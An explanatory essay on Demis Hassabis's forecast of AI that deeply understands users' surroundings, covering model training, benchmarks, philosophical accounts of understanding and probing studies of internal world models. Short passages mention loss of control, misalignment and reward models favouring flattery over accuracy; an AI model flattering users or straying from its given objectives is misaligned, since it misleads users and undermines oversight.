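# Deep and nuanced world understanding in AI, and how to assess its pervasive deployment

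## The forecast and the background it needs

In April 2025, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, what artificial intelligence would look like in 2030. He predicted a system that would be embedded in everyday life and would understand "everything around you in very nuanced and deep ways" (quoted in 9to5Google, *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness*). Hassabis is a computer scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

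In the same interview Hassabis put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, five to ten years away, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. It is easy to run the two predictions together, and VentureBeat's *Watch Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis* (2025) more or less did. But five to ten years from April 2025 means 2030 to 2035. The answer about 2030 describes the near edge of that range, and a system could fit the description while still falling short of AGI. (Hassabis has since narrowed his estimate to within about a year of 2030.)

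### Four claims in one answer

Hassabis's answer was one spoken sentence with four claims in it, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched:

- The system understands. To understand something is to grasp how things depend on one another well enough to explain, predict and act in new cases. A stock of true statements isn't enough, though philosophers disagree about what else it takes.
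- Its understanding covers everything around the user, which means the room, the objects in it, the other people, and what happened there a minute ago.
- That understanding is deep and nuanced. Depth is how far it reaches, both into unfamiliar cases and into the reasons behind the familiar ones. Nuance is responding correctly to the details that change what the right answer is.
- The system is embedded in daily life. People use it so widely, and other systems rely on it so much, that withdrawing it would be costly.

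Suppose someone wearing glasses with a camera picks up a packet of ibuprofen and asks whether they can take two tablets for a headache. Most healthy adults can, but a box of warfarin, a blood thinner, is on the counter with the wearer's name on the label, and taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A system that notices the box has some coverage of the surroundings. If it also changes its answer, it has handled a nuance. It would show depth if it gave the same warning about a blood thinner that textbooks rarely mention, because it understood why the combination is dangerous. But if only five people own the glasses, the system could do all of this perfectly and still be part of only those five people's lives.

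Systems that lack understanding are already embedded in everyday life. A simple spam filter scores each new message by how often its words have appeared in junk mail and in wanted mail, without understanding what an invoice is. Spam filters sort email for a large part of humanity, and email would be close to unusable without them.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, is an example of understanding without embedding. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that it had found strategies professional players had missed for hundreds of years. AlphaGo couldn't explain its moves in words, so it had at most part of what understanding involves. It still predicted and acted well in positions no one had seen before, but almost nobody had a reason to use it.

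### What Hassabis thought was missing, and what worried him

Hassabis told CBS that the systems of early 2025 lacked imagination. He said they were still "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there" and could not yet come up with a new question, conjecture or hypothesis. This is compatible with his account of AlphaGo, because the rules of Go fix the goal and the legal moves, while a scientist has to decide what is worth asking. The gap matters more for AGI than for the 2030 system. It isn't obviously an obstacle to the forecast, since an assistant could understand a kitchen very well without ever proposing a new hypothesis.

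Hassabis named two main risks. People with bad intentions could misuse the technology, and people could lose control of the systems as they become more autonomous and powerful. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he described misuse as a conundrum about access, since a rogue state would want the same tools that help a researcher cure a disease. He thought competition made both risks worse, and he told *60 Minutes* that he feared a race to the bottom on safety. His list had barely changed by 3 December 2026, when he spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event described in *What does it mean to be a scientist* (Zewe, 2026). He said there that the race to deploy AI amplifies the dangers of misuse and of misalignment, in which systems stray from the objectives people give them.

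### How the systems work

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, and the system learns from that collection. CBS News was therefore a little misleading when it said that the programs go out onto the internet for months to learn for themselves. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compares this prediction with the token that came next and assigns a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Nobody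 writes in rules about grammar or drugs, but training favours whatever helps the model predict, including facts about the world. For example, after the words "She takes warfarin, so her doctor told her to avoid", a model whose weights carry some pharmacology will put more probability on "aspirin" than a model with only grammar, so its penalty will be smaller when "aspirin" comes next.

A model that has only had this training continues text, and does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and then train it on feedback. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. If two answers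 have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), so a lead of two points means about 88%. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. A known weakness is that people sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy, and the scores reflect this preference. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge the answers instead, by checking the final result or running the code. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covered an international scientific assessment from February of that year, noted that improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training. Hassabis has suggested that human feedback also gives the model a little indirect contact with the physical world, because the people who provide it live there.

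A system can't learn what is on the kitchen counter from text alone. A multimodal model also takes in other kinds of data, usually images and sound. A common method cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers like those the model uses for tokens, so that it can process words and patches together. Video is handled as a series of pictures, and sound as a series of short slices. Project Astra, the DeepMind prototype in the broadcast, was multimodal, and the *60 Minutes* team tried it on a pair of glasses. The correspondent Scott Pelley showed Astra some paintings, which it identified, and it made up a story about the lonely woman in Edward Hopper's *Automat*. This is good evidence that Astra could connect an image with words, but weak evidence that it could understand a user's surroundings, because Hopper's work has been widely written about and the user's kitchen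 has not. A robot in the same programme faced a slightly better test. It had to find the block whose colour comes from mixing yellow and blue, which requires both knowing how colours mix and looking at the table.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. An agent built around a language model runs in a loop. The model receives the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program for editing files, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The examples in the CBS broadcast were booking tickets and shopping online. By September 2026, Montti (2026) was reporting in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that Google's Gemini was moving from giving answers to getting things done.

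Long tasks are hard for agents because mistakes add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. So small gains in reliability, or a habit of checking its own work, can let an agent finish much longer tasks.

DeepMind started with systems that learned by acting. Its first well-known system learned the video game Pong from only the 20,000 pixels on the screen, and for months it could not win a point. Hassabis said at Stanford that perhaps his only scientific surprise in 15 years was how much a system could learn about language from the internet without having to act in the world. Today's agents mostly learned language first and practiced acting afterwards.

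Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so pure guessing gets 25%. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from software projects, and a system gets credit for fixing a bug if the project's own tests then pass. Using a fixed set makes scores comparable, but it also allows questions to leak into training data and developers to tune their models towards widely quoted tests. In addition, a score of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so many narrow leads could be due to chance. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on an interview Hassabis gave that October, he regards high scores on static tests as optimisation on narrow tasks and still looks for original thinking.

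A score always depends on both the model and its harness, the software that sets the model's memory, tools and inputs in a test or a product. A model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them all right once the harness lets it run a calculator. In the Astra demonstration, Astra greeted Pelley by name and said that it was nice to see him again, which the public version of Gemini's voice assistant could not have done. As 9to5Google explained, the internal version kept key details from earlier conversations, along with ten minutes of the current one. Designers usually build this kind of memory by having the software save notes and add them to the model's input, so a text file may account for much of what looked like recognition on television.

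### Where things stand in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. Gemini alone had passed 950 million monthly users by August, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Monthly figures count people who open an app only once a month, so they measure reach and are a poor guide to how much anyone depends on the system.

Agents have improved very fast. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety*, 2026) said they could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Finishing tasks often is a lower bar than finishing them reliably, but the change is still large.

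AI has advanced further still in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

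These results partly answer Hassabis's 2025 complaint. Riemann posed the question, so the proof doesn't show an AI posing a new one, but an argument that long presumably needed many intermediate statements that nobody had thought to conjecture. The proof matters less for the 2030 forecast, which concerns people's surroundings rather than prime numbers. According to heise online, the February assessment found that general-purpose models still failed at counting objects and reasoning about physical space. Newer models may have improved somewhat in the ten months since, but finding the warfarin on the counter depends on skills like these.

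## What understanding requires, and whether a trained model can have it

Better vision may fix a system's failure to notice the warfarin on the counter, but seeing the box is different from understanding why it matters. Philosophers were arguing about what understanding requires long before anyone trained a language model.

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil why summer is warmer than winter. The pupil correctly answers that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet tips towards the sun for part of the year. The teacher then asks what season Australia has in July and what would happen to the seasons if the axis stood upright, and the pupil can't answer either question.

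The pupil does know something, since the explanation is true and came from a good textbook. Knowledge can come in single pieces like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why. Knowledge also passes easily from person to person, as when a stranger tells a traveller when the next train leaves. Understanding is harder to pass on. A teacher who explains type 2 diabetes perfectly can't be sure that anyone in the room understands how the disease works.

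Accurate prediction isn't enough either. A printed almanac gives the time of sunrise for every day of the year and is almost never wrong, but nobody thinks it understands the sun. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) discuss a less obvious case from Douglas Hofstadter. A huge network of dominoes, each of which pops back up after falling, works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone starts it with the number 641, and one domino, in the stretch that falls if the network finds a divisor, stays up. A simulation that tracked every domino would predict this perfectly, but it would show only that the domino stayed up because its neighbours did. The informative reason is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and of how that state changes, does not amount to understanding.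 They don't deny that AI could understand. One could reply that a world model might also track primality, but they think this would make the idea so broad that it explained little and no evidence could count against it.

Consciousness is harder to separate from understanding, because people often have a feeling of insight when they understand something. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil's work supports at least the claim that it isn't sufficient. People often feel sure they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are quite wrong. One kind of understanding may still require conscious experience. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, uses the example of Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and sees a red rose for the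 first time. Mary grasps redness as she never did before, even if she learns no new fact. A system without experiences would lack this kind of understanding, which might matter a great deal if a user wanted to talk about grief, but probably not for a question about ibuprofen.

### What the pupil lacks

Stephen Grimm thinks the pupil hasn't grasped how one thing depends on another. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, he borrows a story from Duncan Pritchard in which a family comes home to find their house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the son believes him. Pritchard says the boy now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies that the boy doesn't understand if he merely accepts the sentence and can repeat it, but he understands a little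 if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound. The fire chief understands much more.

Grimm's test is therefore whether someone can say what would have happened if things had been different. One thing can depend on another without being caused by it in the ordinary sense. For example, Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, although nothing had to act on her physically to make her one.

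Jonathan Kvanvig also treats connections as central to understanding, but he means the explanatory and conceptual links between a person's pieces of information, and he cares less about where the information came from. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and says this reader could understand the history. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge, which rules out luck of that sort. The disagreement matters for language models because training rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. A model's correct answer is no accident if the text is reliably right, but if the text mixes truth and falsehood, a correct answer may be closer to the dyslexic reader's luck. In that case, the model would lack understanding on Grimm's view but might have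 it on Kvanvig's.

A second group of philosophers identifies understanding with abilities. Alison Hills describes someone who believes, on good authority, that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, but who cannot say whether it is wrong to eat fish or animals that live well. Hills says that understanding takes "cognitive control", which includes being able to give and follow explanations and to draw the right conclusions in similar cases. De Regt has a related test for scientific theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. For example, someone who understands gases can see at once that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. De Regt's test explains what is wrong with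 the domino simulation better than Grimm's does. The simulation could answer any what-if question by running the whole machine again with a different number, but it could never predict the result without that run.

Kareem Khalifa disputes that these abilities are special. He argues that understanding is just knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are the ones scientists use whenever they test a hypothesis. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, by contrast, argues that Hills's list is too narrow and can't account for what people learn about morality from their own experience.

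Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, offers a third account. To understand something is to have a small "representational kernel" and the ability to generate from it whatever information one needs. The pupil's topic shows how much a kernel can hold. Let *L* be a place's latitude and *d* the latitude where the sun stands directly overhead that day. Ignoring small corrections, daylight lasts 2*H*/15 hours, where

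cos *H* = −tan *L* × tan *d*

London is at 51.5 degrees, and at midsummer *d* equals the tilt of the Earth's axis, 23.4 degrees. *H* is then about 123 degrees and the day lasts about 16.4 hours, roughly a quarter of an hour less than the almanac's figure. An almanac would need more than 60,000 entries to list the day length for every day and every whole degree of latitude. Even with that almanac, we couldn't answer the teacher's second question, but we can with the formula. If the axis stood upright, *d* would always be zero, every day would last 12 hours everywhere, and there would be almost no seasons. If it tilted by 40 degrees, the right-hand side would fall below −1, no value of *H* would fit, and the midsummer sun would never set in London.

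Wilkenfeld also requires the ability to use the kernel, because neither a formula on a page nor a zip file understands anything. The account is interesting for language models because the training penalty of −log *p* is also a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits needed to store the next token given the model's prediction. This is one bit if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. Training a language model therefore means training a compressor of text. It doesn't follow that the model has compressed what the text is about, and the later arguments over meaning are largely about this difference.

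### Depth and nuance in one patient's case

Grimm's account gives a natural definition of depth, on which understanding is deeper when it extends to more unfamiliar cases and includes more of the reasons. Someone chopping onions understands why their eyes are watering if they know that the onions are responsible. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds the knife releases understands it more deeply, and can also say what would happen with another vegetable that contains the same compounds, or with an onion bred to lack them. Covering more cases usually goes with knowing more reasons, but not always, since an almanac with more latitudes covers more cases and contains no more reasons. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* recommends the range and precision of someone's predictions as a rough measure of how much they understand, but says firmly that predicting and understanding aren't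 the same.

Nuance is closer to what Hills was testing with the question about fish. It means changing the answer when a detail of the situation or the person matters, and keeping the answer the same when a detail makes no difference. A system that adds a warning every time someone mentions a medicine would have caught the warfarin, but it would also have given mistaken warnings about nearly everything else in the cabinet.

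Suppose a bus driver with high blood pressure tells an AI adviser that she badly wants to avoid a stroke, and asks whether she should request a higher dose of her tablets. Her readings are high, but the log on her phone shows that she skips the tablet on most working days.

Someone who knew only the textbook facts might say yes, because her pressure is too high on this dose and a bigger dose usually lowers it further. This would be bad advice, because she would presumably still skip the tablet at work, and on her days off she would take a dose that might be too strong.

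The log is the detail that changes the answer, but it is easy to misread. An adviser could take her words at face value and ignore what she does, or decide from what she does that she doesn't really care about strokes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two traditions that would each help here. Wilhelm Dilthey thought that we understand an episode in someone's life when we see how it serves what they value. Critical theorists reply that people's behaviour often has causes they don't mention or haven't noticed, such as their economic conditions. The tablet is a diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more water for several hours, and her route has no toilet. She wants to avoid a stroke and also to get through her shift. A nuanced adviser would ask her what happens on working days before recommending anything.

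An adviser with a deep understanding of how the tablet works can predict that switching to another diuretic would probably leave her with the same problem, while a drug that relaxes the blood vessels probably wouldn't. Taking the tablet after an early shift might solve the problem, but taking it at bedtime would disrupt her sleep. Her doctor would have to agree to any of these changes. The same understanding would help the adviser with a teacher who can't leave a classroom. A pharmacologist who could explain all of this but never looked at the log would have depth without nuance. A receptionist might have the nuance to notice that drivers skip their water tablets, but wouldn't have much depth without knowing which other tablets would cause the same trouble.

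Neither definition quite captures the ability to build a new map from new evidence. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that hold the same map of six places and use the same method to find routes, so they give identical answers to every possible question about the map. Both then receive reports about a new environment, covering all fifteen possible connections between six places. One builds a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference. Similarly, an adviser could apply everything in the medical literature very well and still be unable to work out something about this driver that nobody has written down.

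### Right answers from a look-up table

All of this defines understanding mostly by what a person or system can do, which may be a mistake. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour and storing them all in a machine. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test shorter than an hour. But it only looks up replies, and any intelligence they display belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

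No one could build this machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So a physical system that talks sensibly about whatever comes up must generate its answers from something vastly smaller than the full list, which is most of what Wilkenfeld requires. Block's conceptual point still holds, because a machine that can't be built can still show that behaviour and understanding are different. But good behaviour in unfamiliar cases is much stronger evidence of understanding than the thought experiment might suggest.

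A real system could work like Block's machine on some questions but not others. A model can recall an answer that appears many times in its training text instead of working it out, and models sometimes give a correct definition and then fail to apply it, like the pupil.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers can't understand appeared in 1980, in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, retell it, someone who can't read Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book, which lays down what Chinese symbols to write in response to any others. People outside pass in questions. The person follows the rules and passes out fluent answers, without understanding a word. Spelled out, the argument runs:

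1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by their shapes, without using what they mean.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run the same program by hand and would still understand no Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough to give a computer understanding, it would be enough to give the person understanding too.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The systems reply rejects premise 3. The person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and any understanding would belong to the whole, including the rule book and the notes. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a system inside a person can do things the person can't. For example, an immune system can recognise a virus the person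 has never heard of. Searle's answer needs a reason why understanding couldn't work the same way, and his thought experiment doesn't provide one.

The story also relies on readers being able to picture the work. A language model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion arithmetic operations per token. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 60,000 years to produce one token. It seems unwise to trust anyone's intuition about what would be going on in that room.

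Defenders of the robot reply concede that the room understands nothing, but they attribute this to its isolation from the world. They argue that if the program ran in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would connect with things. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the person inside wouldn't know that some of the outgoing symbols moved an arm. Again, this is true of the person but doesn't settle whether the robot understands. The robot reply therefore depends on the systems reply, because cameras can make a difference, possibly a large one, only if the whole system could understand and not just the person inside.

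Searle's conclusion covers every possible program. If he was right, no improvement in training could give a program understanding, and an assistant built in 2030 would understand no more than the simplest chatbot. No test score could count against him either, since he stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. He accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, but one with causal powers that a program alone doesn't provide.

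### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into the symbol grounding problem. He compared a computer's situation to learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Applied to language models, the argument has these steps:

1. In such a system, symbols get their definitions only from other symbols.
2. Definitions that never lead outside the symbols can't give any of them a meaning.
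3. A model trained on text has only symbols to learn from.
4. So the model's words have no meaning for it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, and the octopus, which has never encountered anything the words refer to, can't help. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between language and something outside it, and conclude that no system, however large, can learn that relation from the form of language alone.

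The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. The octopus had heard only small talk, while a language model was trained on an enormous amount of text about bears and can give usable advice about them. But good advice doesn't refute the claim about meaning, which needs a different kind of reply.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 2. On their view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts. People mean something by "justice" and "prime number", though nobody has ever perceived either. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) explains how a model can learn these roles from text. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. "Warfarin" would be near the names of other blood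 thinners, and its relations to "bleeding" and "aspirin" would capture much of what a pharmacist knows about the drug.

But roles alone may leave something out. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" everywhere in the training text. In the swapped text, most people would be left-handed and the heart would sit slightly to the right, but the relations between words would have the same structure, and a model trained on it would be just as consistent. Those relations therefore can't determine which side each word refers to. This wouldn't matter in an essay about handedness, but it would matter to someone relying on AI glasses to tell whether the warfarin is on the left or the right.

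*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) separates these two issues. Relational grounding concerns the structure of relations among words or internal representations, and referential grounding concerns their connection to things outside the model. Language models aren't classical symbol systems, so the paper follows Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière in calling the updated puzzle the vector grounding problem. It also argues that if a language model can refer to things at all, it must do so through relational structure. On this view, Piantadosi and Hill have described a necessary part of the answer, but perhaps not all of it.

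Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen attack premise 3 instead. They argue that a model's words can refer to things because its training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) retell Mandelkern and Linzen's main example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She believes nothing else about him. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. Her words still refer to Peano because she inherits the reference from the community that uses his name, and perhaps a language model can do the same.

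The example may well show that a model's words refer, but it does very little to show that the model understands. Lucy refers to Peano successfully while understanding nothing about him, and her one belief about him is false. A model could inherit the reference of every word in English and still understand no more than the pupil does. Crediting it with understanding still requires showing that it grasps how the things those words refer to depend on one another.

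Training on images and actions also undermines premise 3, and more directly. The leading models of 2026 learn from pictures and sound as well as text, and many of them work as agents. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then finds that it can't open it. The agent's use of the word "delete" has had an effect in the world, which is the sort of connection the sceptics were asking for. They caution that the agent mostly receives the result as more text, that the result changes the model's weights only if developers use the episode for further training, and that the agent has no body to hurt. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes a model's representations of words.

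Unlike Searle's argument, Harnad's argument and the octopus argument depend on how developers train a system. Both apply fully to a model trained only on text, the kind of system they were aimed at. For a model with a camera and tools, the question is whether pixels and error messages count as contact with the world or are just more symbols. Searle argued in 1980 that camera input would only be more symbols. Harnad required a connection to perception and action, which leaves much more room for a system to qualify.

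### Intentions, and how philosophers now divide

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the most sceptical position among these recent works. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have helped to fix what she said. They also use this role of intentions against Mandelkern and Linzen. Saul Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. To inherit a word's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very lightweight,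 since most speakers couldn't articulate it.

So a lot depends on the second premise, and the support for it is uneven. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only where the word enters the model. As Schüle explains, the model then adjusts each word's representation to its context, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that developers train models only to predict tokens, so any beliefs the models have must be beliefs about tokens. That doesn't seem to follow, because the training goal alone doesn't show what a model comes to represent in order to meet it, and researchers can look inside models to find out. Their point about scope is harder to answer: the same kind of network can process text, proteins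 or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly avoids a plain yes or no. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are among the more favourable. Their *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* sorts what researchers have found inside models into levels of understanding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, a weaker claim than saying they solve it. Wu would drop the general question and credit a system with whichever specific capacities the evidence supports, such as applying a rule, learning one from a description or discovering one from examples. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits neither "stochastic parrot", Bender's term for a system that strings words together by probability, nor "full understander", and that the dispute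 is partly about words.

The dispute is only partly about words, because the two sides disagree about what could change their minds. If understanding consists of abilities, or of grasping how things depend on each other, a model can have more or less of it, and tests and studies of the model's internal workings are relevant evidence. If understanding requires intentions of a particular kind, good answers aren't enough. Even so, the two views can differ little in practice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. On their view, the adviser's sentence about moving the bus driver's tablet to after her shift would have no meaning, but she could still learn from it how to lower her blood pressure.

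## World models: what is found inside the systems

If understanding consists of grasping how things depend on one another, then what goes on inside a trained model is evidence about whether it understands. Researchers who look there are mostly looking for a world model. In its simplest form, this is a set of states together with a rule that gives the next state *s*′ from the present state *s* and an action *a*:

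*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

Where chance plays a part, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state, written *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares and can move left, move right or stay put. The state is the counter's position. "Right, right, left" and "right" are different histories, but both put the counter on the second square, so a system with a world model treats them alike from then on. A table of correlations records only which moves tend to follow which. If the last ten moves were all "stay", the table doesn't show whether the counter has room to move left, but the world model does because it still holds the counter's position. A system can link "warfarin" with "bleeding" through correlation alone, but it needs a world model to keep track of what someone has already swallowed today and work out what two more tablets would do.

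People now use the term much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since it also covers video generators and learned simulators. Gupta and Pruthi note that generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo get the name because their videos seem to obey the laws of physics. But a convincing video of a ball rolling behind a box and out again doesn't show that anything inside the generator kept track of the ball while it was hidden.

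### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

The usual tool for finding such states is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact out of another model's internal activity. It works like this:

1. Researchers choose a fact, such as whether a certain square of a game board is empty, and one of the model's layers, which are its successive stages of processing.
2. They run the model on many inputs for which they know the answer, and record the layer's activity each time as a list of numbers, **x**.
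3. They train the probe to predict the answer from **x** alone. A linear probe learns a list of weights **w** and a number *b*, and answers yes if **w** · **x** + *b* is positive.
4. They test the probe on new inputs, and usually compare it with a probe of a network that has had no training.

The best-known use of probes involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without ever showing it a board or the rules. They withheld every game with one of the possible openings from training, about a quarter of the possibilities. The model still produced legal moves in those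 games, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

Linear probes did badly at reading the board from Othello-GPT's activity. Probes that were small neural networks did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a powerful enough probe might work out the board itself from information about the moves, which the model's activity also carries. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They showed that linear probes could read almost the whole board when trained to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't adjust for whose turn it is.

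A probe can still find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the model's activity mid-game so that the probe showed one disc as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no real game could reach. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board information than the probe alone provides, because the altered board existed only inside the model.

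The result has held up on later models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported accuracies of up to 99%. But Othello is a very small world with no hidden information. Even there, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough once the board is nearly full.

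### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a case where the usual tests were far too favourable. They took the start and end points of real taxi trips in New York, generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on only these lists, using the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

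The model trained on shortest routes made a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, 97% of its routes for new trips were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model often allowed different continuations after each, although the same ones are legal after both. On a test of whether it allowed the same continuations, it scored 10%, while a model that matched the true map would score 100%.

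Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map of Manhattan implied by the models' routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the models made them, the map reconstructed from those routes stayed much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional slips can't explain the flaws in the models' map.

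The bad map mattered when the model had to take detours. The researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. With detours at 1% of turns, 69% were valid, and at 10%, only 8% were.

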